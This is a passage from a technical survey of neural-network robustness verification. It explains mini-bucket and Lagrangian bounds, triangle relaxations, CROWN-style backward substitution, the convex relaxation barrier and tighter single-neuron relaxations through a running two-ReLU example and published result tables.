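| x1, x2 | ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | ReLU(x1 + x2) − x2 | ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
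| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If each ReLU gets its own copy of x2, both can reach 2 when x1 = 1, and the bound is 4, the same as the interval bound. If x2 is subtracted from the first term and added to the second, no entry in the last two columns exceeds 1, so the bound is 2, which is exact. This bound certifies the thresholds 3.5 and 2.5.

Subtracting p·x2 from one term and adding it to the other gives a valid bound for any p. For p between 0 and 2, the bound is 2·max(p, 2 − p), which is 4 for p = 0, 3 for p = 0.5 and 2 for p = 1.

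Both ReLUs involve the same two variables, so the standard partition rule would keep them together and give the exact answer with no trade-off. This example splits the bucket only to show how much accuracy is lost when the link is dropped.

The corner argument fails for most networks, because negative weights after a ReLU can make the output non-convex. For example, the function 1 − |x| on [−1, 1] is 0 at both ends, so a table of corner values would give an upper bound of 0, but the function reaches 1 in the middle. In the running example, though, the bound obtained by subtracting x2 from one term and adding it to the other doesn't depend on the corner argument. ReLU(x1 + x2) − x2 is the larger of x1 and −x2, and ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 is the larger of x1 and x2, so neither can exceed 1 anywhere in the box.

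### How few pixels change a decision

Rahman and colleagues use these bounds to study the robustness of log-linear classifiers, whose score is a sum of functions that each depend on a few variables. Given an image, they look for the most similar image that the classifier labels differently. In the simplest version, they maximize the number of unchanged pixels while requiring the classifier's score to fall to zero or below.

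An upper bound on the number of unchanged pixels is a robustness certificate. If an image has 784 pixels and the bound is 781.6, at most 781 pixels can stay the same when the decision changes. At least three must change, so changing one or two pixels cannot alter the decision.

The difficulty is that the constraint involves every pixel at once. Rahman and colleagues deal with it by Lagrangian relaxation. Suppose the task is to maximise a score F while another score G stays at or below a limit q. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the unconstrained maximum of

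F − λ(G − q)

is an upper bound, because G − q is zero or negative for every permitted assignment, so the extra term can only add to its score. In the full version of their three-variable example, a second set of tables and a limit of 40 leave (1, 0, 1) as the only permitted assignment, with a score of 28. The relaxed maximum is 41 for λ = 0, 34 for λ = 1 and 28 for λ = 7.

Mini-buckets are used for larger problems, where even the relaxed maximum takes too long to compute. Rahman and colleagues compare plain mini-buckets, mini-buckets with one pass of matching, and the iterative cost-shifting scheme. Their fourth method keeps the constraint, gives each function its own copies of its variables, and penalizes disagreement between the copies. This leaves a knapsack problem of choosing one entry from each table to maximize the total score while keeping the total weight within the limit. On the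 three-variable example, this method also gives 28.

The bounds for the 1,600-variable grid, computed with one of the tighter limits tested, show how much the prices contribute. Lower values are better, and running times are in brackets.

| Method | i = 2 | i = 5 | i = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mini-buckets | 1370.4 (1 s) | 1078.4 (2 s) | 951.7 (8 s) |
| With one matching pass | 1040.8 (1 s) | 857.3 (2 s) | 824.1 (12 s) |
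| Iterative cost shifting | 821.9 (35 s) | 819.9 (51 s) | 823.9 (396 s) |
| Knapsack with priced copies | 821.4 (430 s) | 819.9 (214 s) | 819.5 (215 s) |

Iterative cost shifting with mini-buckets of two variables gives a much better bound than plain mini-buckets of ten. Larger mini-buckets don't always help. On a medical-diagnosis benchmark, raising i from 8 to 10 loosened the plain bound from −2692.0 to −2688.4. Dechter and Rish guarantee an improvement only if the new partition merges groups of the old one, though the search for λ may also have contributed to the looser bound.

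For the classifier experiment, Rahman and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on 70 per cent of MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. It classified 97 per cent of images correctly. Over the 21,000 test images, the average upper bound on unchanged pixels was 781.05 with mini-buckets and 780.8 with the knapsack method, which they describe as exact for this measure. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing about 3.2 of them is enough on average to alter the decision, and the mini-bucket bound proves that the average is at least 2.95. The classifier is therefore fragile, and the mini-bucket bound on its robustness is nearly exact.

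They also tried a similarity measure that rewards neighbouring pixels for having the same value, which favours smoother changes. With i = 2, the average bounds were 291.42 for plain mini-buckets, 290.91 with matching, 290.11 with iterative shifting and 290.85 for the knapsack method. Plain mini-buckets took less than 0.05 seconds per image and iterative shifting took 2.8 seconds. These bounds can't be on the paper's defined scale, since adding rewards to a pixel count of about 781 can't reduce it to 291. The methods can still be compared, and their average bounds are all within half a per cent of each other.

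The paper reports averages over images, not certified accuracy. It focuses on finding small changes that succeed, including, in Rahman and colleagues' supplement, changes that turn a digit into another digit chosen in advance. They state that the method can't handle deep neural networks. *FocusBranch* (2026) is a verifier for neural networks that does cover few-pixel changes, but it doesn't use buckets. It bounds the margins with linear functions of the input and minimises these exactly over the few-pixel changes.

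### Why deep-network verifiers don't use buckets

There seems to be no published verifier for deep networks built on mini-buckets, probably because each neuron in a dense layer depends on every neuron in the layer before it. With 784 two-valued inputs, the table for a single neuron would have 2^784 entries, and i can't be smaller than the number of variables in any one function. *Principled Deep Neural Network Training through Linear Programming* (2018) gives exact linear programs for problems with two-valued variables, but their size also grows exponentially with treewidth (the smallest induced width over all orders). A single constraint on 784 variables forces a treewidth of at least 783.

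But density can't be the whole explanation, because a weighted sum doesn't need one big table. One can add the inputs one at a time, with a new variable for each running total, so that each step involves only the old total, one input and the new total. Exact elimination would still take a lot of computation, since each input appears in the running totals of every neuron in the layer, but mini-buckets could give each neuron its own copy of the input. Without Lagrange multipliers on the differences between copies, this would give the interval bounds again.

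Convolutional networks are another reason to doubt that density is the only obstacle. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels of a black-and-white image reads nine two-valued inputs, and a table for them has only 512 entries. If it were the only obstacle, one would expect mini-bucket verifiers for at least the early layers of these networks.

A more basic problem is that a table needs variables with finitely many values, while pixels and neurons usually take real values. Rounding these to a grid makes the bound unsound unless the verifier accounts for the rounding error, and running totals would need fine grids. This effort seems misplaced for a ReLU network, since each neuron has an exact formula much shorter than any table.

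The MNIST experiment also shows that density causes no difficulty when the dense function is a plain sum. The linear classifier's constraint involves all 784 pixels, but a single multiplier splits it into 784 one-pixel terms. In a deep network, a ReLU follows each sum and prevents this separation. To preserve it, a verifier has to cut the network between the sum and the ReLU.

### Pricing the copies in a network

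Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, make exactly this cut. For every value that enters a ReLU, they create two copies: a, which the affine layer produces, and b, which the ReLU receives. The original problem requires a = b. The relaxed problem drops this requirement and charges a price ρ for disagreement. Written for an upper bound, it is to maximise

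output + Σ ρ·(a − b),

where the sum runs over all the copied values. Any choice of prices gives a valid bound, since the extra terms vanish when the copies agree.

For fixed Lagrange multipliers, the problem splits into one subproblem per layer. The first maximises a linear function over the input set, which is easy for a box. In each later subproblem, the neurons can be optimised independently. Each neuron's optimum is at its lower bound, zero or its upper bound, so the solver evaluates these three points and keeps the best. It needs bounds on every neuron beforehand, which it gets from interval propagation and another fast method. A dense layer then requires a matrix multiplication instead of an exponentially large table. To improve the multipliers, the solver compares the two copies of each variable in the current solution and adjusts the corresponding multiplier in proportion to their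 difference.

In the running example, each ReLU input lies in [−2, 2]. Charge the same price p for both. Each ReLU then contributes the maximum of ReLU(b) − p·b, which for p between 0 and 1 is the larger of 2 − 2p and 2p. The affine part contributes the maximum of p·(x1 + x2) + p·(x1 − x2) = 2p·x1, which is 2p. The total is

2·max(2 − 2p, 2p) + 2p.

This is 4 at p = 0, falls to 3 at p = 0.5 and then rises. Using unequal values instead of a single p does not improve the bound, so 3 is the best this decomposition can give.

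Penalizing differences between the copies of x2 gave the exact answer of 2, so the result depends on where the cut is made. Copying x2 keeps each ReLU attached to its own inputs, and the box limits both together. If the cut is just before the ReLU, the ReLU's input can take any value in [−2, 2], with a penalty that is linear in that value.

Bunel and colleagues show that with the best Lagrange multipliers, their bound equals that of the triangle relaxation, a linear program that replaces each ReLU's graph with the smallest convex region that contains it. The decomposition is faster than general-purpose solvers, which treat the problem as an arbitrary linear program. It uses the same operations as a forward and a backward pass, runs well on graphics processors and can stop at any point with a valid bound. Given the same multipliers on the values before the ReLU, its bound is at least as tight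 as that of an earlier method by Dvijotham and colleagues, which assigns multipliers to each neuron's value both before and after the ReLU.

Bunel and colleagues measured the effect on complete verification by using the bounds in a branch-and-bound search on three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property. They compared this with using Gurobi, a commercial solver, on the same relaxation.

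| Network | Gurobi: average time | Gurobi: timeouts | Decomposition: average time | Decomposition: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,589 s | 10.6% | 369 s | 5.8% |
| Wide | 2,912 s | 50.7% | 891 s | 18.0% |
| Deep | 3,007 s | 54.0% | 385 s | 6.8% |

Hardware accounts for part of the difference. Gurobi ran on one processor core and solved its subproblems one at a time, while the decomposition ran on a graphics processor and solved 200 to 300 at once. The authors count this as an advantage of the method, which is fair, since Gurobi's algorithm would be hard to run in the same way. On the base network, the decomposition solved more than three times as many subproblems as Gurobi in about a quarter of the time. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) later built a complete verifier around these bounds in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*.

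### Elimination without tables

Buckets can hold linear inequalities over real variables instead of tables. Dechter and Rish list Fourier elimination, also known as Fourier–Motzkin elimination, among the algorithms that follow the bucket scheme. To remove a variable, it rewrites each inequality that contains the variable as a lower or an upper bound on it. It then replaces these inequalities with new ones that require every lower bound to be at most every upper bound. The new inequalities don't contain the variable, and they have a solution exactly when the old ones do.

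The running example shows how this works. Let y1 and y2 be the ReLU outputs, and suppose that the question is whether y1 + y2 can reach c. For inputs in [−2, 2], the triangle relaxation includes the upper limits

y1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and y2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1.

Eliminating y1 and then y2 from these limits and from c ≤ y1 + y2 cancels the x2 terms and leaves c ≤ x1 + 2. Since x1 is at most 1, c is at most 3, the same bound as from the best multipliers.

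Splitting the bucket corresponds to removing x2 from each limit separately, using only x2 ≤ 1 in the first and x2 ≥ −1 in the second. Both limits become x1/2 + 3/2, and their sum gives c ≤ x1 + 3, so the bound is 4. This bound is still sound because it follows from the original inequalities, but the x2 terms no longer cancel.

Exact elimination of a variable from linear inequalities can rapidly increase the number of inequalities, rather than the size of tables. Eliminating a variable with 10 lower and 10 upper bounds replaces 20 inequalities with 100, and the next variable may appear in all of them. Linear bound propagation avoids this growth by keeping only one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron.

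## Linear relaxations and linear bound propagation

The bound of 3 on the running example came from one linear upper bound on each ReLU. These upper bounds are part of the triangle relaxation. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) used this relaxation to approximate a whole network by a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Every method in this section uses the triangle relaxation or a looser version of it, but the methods differ in how much computation they use to get the best bound from it.

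### The triangle and its linear program

Suppose a ReLU has input z and output y, and z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Over this interval the graph of the ReLU consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains both is the triangle with these three points as corners. Its sides give three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

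The third side is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). It is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where it is too high by −ul/(u − l). In the running example, both ReLU inputs lie in [−2, 2], so the upper line is y = z/2 + 1 and the largest error is 1. The triangle has an area of 2, while IBP allows every pair (z, y) in the rectangle [−2, 2] × [0, 2], which has an area of 8.

If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is a straight line over the interval and needs no relaxation. All the error therefore comes from unstable neurons, and it is small for those whose interval barely crosses zero.

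To certify an input x0, a verifier solves one linear program for each rival class. It minimises the margin subject to these constraints:

- every input coordinate stays within ε of its value in x0;
- z = Wy + b for every affine layer, where y holds the outputs of the layer before (or the inputs themselves);
- y = z for every neuron with l ≥ 0, and y = 0 for every neuron with u ≤ 0;
- the three triangle inequalities hold for every unstable neuron.

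Every real forward pass satisfies all of these inequalities, so a positive minimum for every rival class proves that the network is robust at x0. Ehlers gives similar inequalities for max-pooling nodes, which output the largest of several inputs.

In the running example, the linear program maximises y1 + y2. The two upper lines again add up to x1 + 2, which gives the bound of 3. This bound certifies the threshold 3.5, which IBP could not do. One optimal solution is x = (1, 0) with y1 = y2 = 1.5, but both neurons actually output 1 at this input, so the network's output is 2. The input is therefore a false alarm for the threshold 2.5 but a real counterexample for 1.5.

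### Where the intervals come from

The triangle depends on l and u, so a verifier needs an interval for every neuron before it can build the linear program. Ehlers first computes these intervals with interval arithmetic. He then solves two linear programs per neuron to find its lowest and highest values, and uses the narrower intervals to build tighter triangles. This process can be repeated several times.

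He also adds the condition for a counterexample to the constraints. The resulting intervals need to hold only for allowed inputs that violate the property, so they can be much narrower.

For example, suppose some input gives y1 + y2 > 2.5. Since y1 + y2 is at most x1 + 2, x1 must be above 0.5. Both ReLU inputs, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, are then above −0.5, so their intervals shrink from [−2, 2] to [−0.5, 2]. The upper line for the new interval is y ≤ 0.8z + 0.4. Adding this bound for both neurons gives y1 + y2 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This contradicts the assumption, so y1 + y2 never exceeds 2.5. With enough rounds, the same argument proves every threshold above 2 in this example. Each round requires solving two linear programs per neuron.

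### Any dual point is a certificate

A linear program for a deep network has variables for every neuron, and a verifier has to solve a separate program for each image and each rival class. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, considered this intractable with standard solvers and worked with the dual problem instead.

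A point in the dual is a set of non-negative weights, one for each inequality. Multiplying the inequalities by their weights and adding them up gives a new inequality that also holds. If only the objective and a constant remain, the constant bounds the objective. In the running example, giving weight 1 to both upper lines and to x1 ≤ 1 leaves y1 + y2 ≤ 3.

Other weights give worse but still correct bounds. For any t between 0 and 1, we can replace a share t of the term z/2 in each upper line with its largest value, 1. The lines then sum to (1 − t)·x1 + 2 + 2t, and the bound is 3 + t. At t = 1 this is the interval bound of 4. A solver that starts at t = 1 and lowers t can stop at t = 0.4, because a bound of 3.4 already certifies the threshold 3.5.

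Stopping early on the original linear program doesn't give an upper bound. A solver that halts at x = (0, 0) with y1 = y2 = 1 has found a permitted total of 2, but it hasn't established how much higher the total can go.

Wong and Kolter's main observation is that running a modified network backward gives dual points for a ReLU network without a solver. The computation starts with the coefficients of the margin and multiplies them by the transposed weight matrices, last layer first, as backpropagation does. The coefficient passes unchanged through a neuron that is always on and becomes zero at one that is always off. At an unstable neuron, if a higher output would lower the margin, the computation multiplies the coefficient by u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper side. If a higher output would raise the margin, it multiplies the coefficient by α, which the user can set to any number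 between 0 and 1.

The slope of the lower bound can be chosen because the triangle has two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Weighting them by 1 − α and α gives y ≥ αz, a line through the origin with slope α. Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l) everywhere, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one and the whole backward pass linear.

They compared these bounds with layer-by-layer intervals on a network with random weights, two inputs, two outputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. For a perturbation of 0.05, the true range of the first output is 1.81 to 1.85. Their relaxation followed the true output region closely, while the intervals gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47. At a perturbation of 0.25, their bounds were much looser too, because more neurons were unstable.

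### Backward substitution

One can reach the same kind of bound without mentioning duality. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, call their version CROWN. It keeps one lower and one upper line for each neuron, and computes an upper bound on an output as follows:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs, plus a constant.
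2. Replace each ReLU output by a line in that ReLU's input. Use the upper line if the coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative.
3. Replace each ReLU input by its affine formula in the outputs of the layer before, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Maximise the resulting linear function over the perturbation set.

Computing a lower bound requires swapping the two lines in step 2. The sign rule makes the method sound because a negative coefficient turns a lower bound on a neuron into an upper bound on the output.

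The last step has a closed formula. If the linear function is a·x + b and X contains all points within ε of x0 in the ℓ∞ norm, the maximum is

a·x0 + ε(|a1| + |a2| + …) + b.

For another ℓp norm, the sum in brackets becomes the ℓq norm of a, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ1 perturbations, this is the largest |ai|. Unlike IBP, the method can therefore use an ℓ1 perturbation set without replacing it with a box.

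In the running example both coefficients are +1, so step 2 uses the two upper lines and the bound is 3, as in the linear program. The x2 terms cancel because the method substitutes the input bounds only at the end. The same cancellation occurs in the stack of 20 reflections for which IBP returned [−1024, 1024]. When every neuron is active, both lines coincide with the ReLU, so backward substitution multiplies the 20 matrices together and gives the exact range, [−1, 1].

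Steps 2 to 5 need l and u for every neuron, so a verifier runs the whole procedure for each one, starting with the first layer. Bounding a neuron in layer 10 requires a pass back through ten layers, so the total number of layers traversed grows with the square of the depth. The original implementation of CROWN could bound a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

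The activation function need not be a ReLU, as long as two lines can enclose it. For the sigmoid and tanh functions, Zhang and colleagues choose the upper line according to where the interval lies. If it is left of zero, where the curve bends upward, they join the curve's two end points. If it is right of zero, where the curve bends downward, they use a tangent. If it contains zero, they use the line that starts at the curve's left end point and touches the curve further right, or join the end points if the point of contact would fall outside the interval.

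Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe how these methods relate to each other. DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives the same bounds as CROWN but also accounts for floating-point rounding. Two earlier methods, DeepZ and the Fast-Lin algorithm of Weng and colleagues, require the lower line to be parallel to the upper one. They give the same bounds as each other and as Wong and Kolter's fixed choice of α. CROWN does not require parallel lines, which allowed it to certify radii up to 26 per cent larger than Fast-Lin's. Stopping the substitution after a single layer and using the intervals there gives IBP.

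### The free slope

The minimum of s shows how much the lower line matters. The true minimum is 0, for example at (−1, 0). If both neurons use the lower line y ≥ αz, then

s(x) ≥ α(x1 + x2) + α(x1 − x2) = 2α·x1,

and the smallest value of 2α·x1 on the box is −2α.

| Slope α | Lower bound on s |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2 |
| 0.5 (parallel to the upper line) | −1 |
| 0 | 0 (exact) |

IBP also gives the exact minimum here, because no ReLU output can be negative. So linear bounds with a badly chosen slope can be looser than interval bounds.

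CROWN and DeepPoly use each neuron's own interval to choose a slope that keeps the lower line close to the ReLU. A natural measure of closeness is the area between the two, which is α·l²/2 + (1 − α)·u²/2. It is smallest at α = 0 if the interval extends further below zero than above, and at α = 1 if it extends further above. In the running example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the area is 2 for every α, and minimizing it can give either the exact bound of 0 or the bound of −2.

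No rule that looks only at the neuron's interval can always be right, because the best slope also depends on what the network does with the neuron's output. Take the function s(x) − k·x1 for some k between 0 and 2. (A ReLU network can pass x1 on to a later layer by computing ReLU(x1 + 1) − 1, since that neuron is always on.) Its true minimum is 0 for each such k, and the lower bound is

−|2α − k|.

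The best slope is therefore k/2. This is 0 for the original function, 0.5 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2, although the two unstable neurons have the same intervals in all three cases.

*Beta-CROWN* (2021) points out that CROWN and DeepPoly cannot use extra running time to tighten their bounds. The method now called α-CROWN, from *Fast and Complete* (2020), can, because it searches for good slopes with a fast gradient-based procedure on parallel hardware. At each step, the verifier computes the bound, differentiates it with respect to every slope, moves each slope a little in the direction that improves the bound, and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. For k = 1, starting at α = 1 with a step size of 0.1 gives slopes of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 and bounds of −1, −0.6 and −0.2, all valid.

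The verifier α,β-CROWN still works this way. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it builds a linear lower bound on the quantity that should stay positive and checks the bound's minimum over the box. Vorobyov and Ilyushin write that it uses optimised slopes first and splits the problem into cases only if the resulting bounds are too loose.

### Optimising the intermediate bounds

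If the hidden neurons' intervals are fixed, the best slopes give exactly the optimum of the linear program for those intervals. This follows from Wong and Kolter's form of the dual, in which the slopes are the only free variables. A tighter bound therefore requires tighter intervals. A hidden neuron's interval comes from a backward pass with its own slopes, so a verifier can optimise those slopes as well.

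Let h(x) = s(x) − x1, and suppose the next layer computes ReLU(h) − h. Since h is never negative, this output is always 0. A first pass with slope 1 finds only that h is at least −1, and the upper lines show that it is at most 2. With the interval [−1, 2], the neuron counts as unstable and has the upper line 2(h + 1)/3, so

ReLU(h) − h ≤ 2/3 − h/3.

With the best slopes in the final pass, the verifier proves h ≥ 0 and lowers the bound to 2/3. The linear program can't improve on this, because its triangle is built from the interval [−1, 2]. But if the verifier optimises the slopes in the first pass, it finds the interval [0, 2], which makes the neuron stable and the bound exactly 0.

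The first hidden layer doesn't need this treatment because its intervals over a box are already exact. In later layers the number of slopes grows quickly. If 1,000 neurons follow a layer with 1,000 unstable ones, giving each its own set of slopes requires a million slopes for the lower bounds alone. The treatment helps most where an interval only just crosses zero, since a small improvement then removes that neuron's relaxation error.

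Optimising every interval can tighten the bounds only up to a limit. To reach that limit, one can solve a linear program for the lowest and highest value of each neuron, layer by layer, and build every triangle from the results. No choice of slopes can give narrower intervals or a better final bound. Salman and colleagues measured how good this limit is.

### The convex relaxation barrier experiment

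Salman and colleagues' framework covers methods that replace each activation function with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on its output over a given input interval. For a ReLU, the tightest such pair forms a triangle. They also prove that this relaxation has the same optimum as its own dual and as the dual of the original problem, which keeps the real activation functions. Dvijotham and colleagues had proposed the second dual, which looks as if it should be tighter. Salman and colleagues call the common optimum the convex relaxation barrier.

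The experiment compares three ways of using the triangle:

- The greedy method is Wong and Kolter's backward pass, with fixed slopes throughout.
- The last-layer method takes its intervals from the greedy method and solves only the final linear program exactly.
- The full method also solves linear programs for the intervals of all hidden neurons, and so reaches the barrier.

The full method takes a lot of computation. Salman and colleagues estimate that applying it to ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons requires solving about 100,000 linear programs. At ten seconds each, this would take a single machine more than 11 days. They solved around 100 million problems on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, using more than 22 years of processor time.

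The first part of the experiment gives lower and upper bounds on the robust error, which is 100 per cent minus the true robust accuracy, on the MNIST digits. The lower bounds come from counterexamples found by projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, and by an exact solver that represents the state of each ReLU with a binary variable. The upper bounds come from proofs by the exact solver and the relaxations. The networks in the table have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and all figures are percentages.

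| Training | ε | PGD (lower bound) | Exact solver (lower to upper bound) | Full linear program (upper bound) | Greedy (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37 | 53.37 to 94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 |
| Against attacks | 0.03 | 4.17 | 4.18 to 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
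| Against attacks | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| For certification | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| For certification | 0.3 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

The last two networks were trained to make Wong and Kolter's bound as good as possible. The exact solver always finished on these networks, so its two bounds coincide. On the others it often reached its one-hour limit, and the true robust error lies within the stated range.

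For the network trained against attacks, at ε = 0.1, the full linear program certifies about 10 percentage points more images than the greedy method. But its upper bound on the robust error, 61.59 per cent, is still at least 27 points too high, because the exact solver proved that the true error is at most 34.37 per cent. So more than a quarter of the test images are robust, but no method subject to the barrier can certify them.

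The row for ordinary training at ε = 0.05 is weaker evidence. The full linear program is almost 45 points above the attack, but the exact solver's range is 41 points wide, so the relaxation may account for as little as 4 points. For networks trained for certification, the gap is at most 3 points in the two rows shown.

The second part of the experiment asks how large a perturbation each method can rule out. For ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest radius that each relaxation could certify and the smallest at which PGD found a counterexample. This part also covers convolutional networks of several widths and depths, and fully connected networks with up to nine hidden layers of 500 neurons. Some average radii for MNIST are:

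| Network and training | Greedy | Last-layer | Full | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, ordinary | 0.0150 | 0.0163 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 |
| Small convolutional, against attacks | 0.0734 | 0.0771 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 |
| Small convolutional, for certification | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 |
| Nine layers of 500, against attacks | 0.0208 | 0.0220 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 |

For MNIST networks trained normally or against attacks, the relaxations generally certified radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than those at which PGD succeeded. For networks trained for certification, the factor was mostly below 1.5, and on CIFAR-10 it was typically between 1.5 and 2. Networks with random weights showed similar gaps. The full linear program did not come close to PGD in any of these cases.

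These numbers are approximate. To save time, the searches with linear programs stopped once the remaining uncertainty in the radius was 5 per cent of the greedy value. For the network trained for certification, the gain from 0.1532 to 0.1608 is one such step. PGD can also miss counterexamples, so the true safe radius may be smaller than the PGD figure. In the first part, however, PGD came within 3 percentage points of the exact robust error wherever that was known. This suggests that the relaxation also causes most of the gap in the second part, although the comparison covers only networks trained for certification.

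### What the barrier covers

The barrier applies to IBP, Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly, and Wong and Kolter's method. It also applies to the later α-CROWN and the Lagrangian decomposition of Bunel and colleagues when they compute their intervals within the same framework. Better slopes, better solvers and faster hardware can bring these methods closer to the barrier but not past it.

Despite its name, the barrier applies only to convex relaxations that treat each neuron separately. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the smallest convex region containing that set. The smallest convex region containing every reachable combination of inputs and neuron values would therefore give the exact answer, which is 2 in the running example. Describing this region is generally too hard, but there are many relaxations between it and separate triangles. *Beta-CROWN* names kPoly,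 OptC2V and PRIMA as verifiers that pass the barrier by relaxing several neurons together, and Salman and colleagues mention semidefinite programming, which can also account for interactions within a layer.

Branch and bound, which removes unstable neurons by splitting their intervals, is also outside the framework, as are exact solvers and methods that bound how fast the network's output can change. Ehlers' use of the counterexample condition is outside it too. The full method of Salman and colleagues computes its intervals from the perturbation set alone, so its best bound on the running example is 3, while Ehlers' argument certified the threshold 2.5 using only triangle relaxations.

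The size of the gap also depends on the network. The theorems hold for every network in the framework, but they don't establish how far the barrier is from the true answer. Salman and colleagues note that some applications don't need tight bounds and that training can produce networks on which the relaxation is accurate.

They trace the looseness to three sources. Each unstable neuron adds some error, errors in early intervals widen later ones, and the relaxation of a layer treats its inputs as if they filled a box. In the running example, the intervals of both ReLU inputs are exact, so no error carries over from earlier intervals. But the triangle relaxation, like IBP, includes every input pair in the square around the diamond of possible pairs. Relaxing the two ReLUs together over that square would still give a bound of 3, while relaxing them together over the diamond would give 2.

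## Tighter convex relaxations

The triangle relaxation depends only on the sum that enters a ReLU, so it ignores which inputs produced that sum and the neighbouring neuron's output for the same inputs. Tighter relaxations restore some of this information. They need more computation, but they lower the bound in the running example from 3 to between 2 and 2.41.

### One neuron over its whole input box

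Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still relax one neuron at a time, but they bound its output in terms of all its inputs. For y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), the sum x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2 because x1 is at most 1. Zero is also at most 1 + x2, because x2 is at least −1. Therefore y1 ≤ 1 + x2, and the same argument gives y2 ≤ 1 − x2. The two bounds add up to 2, the true maximum, so this relaxation certifies the threshold 2.5.

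Swapping the roles of the inputs also gives y1 ≤ 1 + x1. The triangle's upper line for this neuron, 1 + (x1 + x2)/2, is the average of the two new limits, so it is never below the smaller one. At (x1, x2) = (1, 0), the triangle allows y1 to reach 1.5, while the new limits allow at most 1.

In general, let y = ReLU(w·x + b), with each input xi in a known interval. Call the end of the interval where wi·xi is smallest the low end, li, and the other the high end, ui. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of w·x + b when the inputs in I are at their low ends and all others are at their high ends. Suppose ℓ(I) is at least 0, but becomes negative if one more input h moves to its low end. Then

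y ≤ Σ wi(xi − li) + ℓ(I)·(xh − lh)/(uh − lh),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. For an unstable neuron, these inequalities, together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ w·x + b and the input box, describe the smallest convex region that contains every possible combination of inputs and output. In the example, setting I = {x2} and h = x1 gives ℓ(I) = 0 and the limit y1 ≤ 1 + x2.

The barrier of Salman and colleagues doesn't apply here, because their framework relaxes the ReLU as a function of one number. (*Beta-CROWN* lists OptC2V, a verifier built on the new inequalities, among the methods that relax several neurons together, but it relaxes them one by one.)

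The advantage over the triangle can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron sums n inputs, each between −1 and 1, and half of them are 1 and half are −1. The sum is 0, so the neuron outputs 0. The triangle for the interval [−n, n] allows an output of n/2 at this point, while the new relaxation allows only 0. The new relaxation is exact at every corner of the input box because a corner is not an average of other points in the box.

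### Finding the right inequality

A neuron with n inputs needs at least n of these upper limits and may need exponentially many. For n = 100 the worst case is about 5 × 10^30. A verifier can still use them, because it can quickly find the one that a given point violates most:

1. For each input, compute how far it lies from its low end, as a share of the interval's width.
2. Starting with the smallest share, add inputs to I for as long as ℓ(I) stays at or above 0.
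3. Use the next input, which would make ℓ(I) negative, as h.

At (1, 0), x2 is halfway along its interval and x1 is at its high end. So x2 goes into I, x1 becomes h, and the resulting limit y1 ≤ 1 + x2 rules out the triangle's value of 1.5. Sorting takes on the order of n·log n steps, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show how to reduce this to order n. The whole relaxation can therefore be solved in polynomial time, despite the number of inequalities.

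OptC2V first solves the linear program of the triangle relaxation. It then adds, for each neuron, the inequality that the solution violates most, and solves the program again. In the experiments, it did this three times for every bound.

A faster method, FastC2V, keeps a single upper line per neuron, like CROWN and DeepPoly. A backward pass finds an input that maximises the bound, and a forward pass then computes the value that the current lines allow each neuron at that input. If a neuron's value violates one of the new inequalities, that inequality replaces its upper line. In the running example, the triangle lines add up to x1 + 2, so every input with x1 = 1 maximises the bound. If the backward pass returns (1, 0), FastC2V replaces both lines and the bound falls to 2 in one round. If it returns (1, 1), only the line for y2 changes, and the bound stays at 3 until a second round lowers it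 to 2.

### How many more images it certifies

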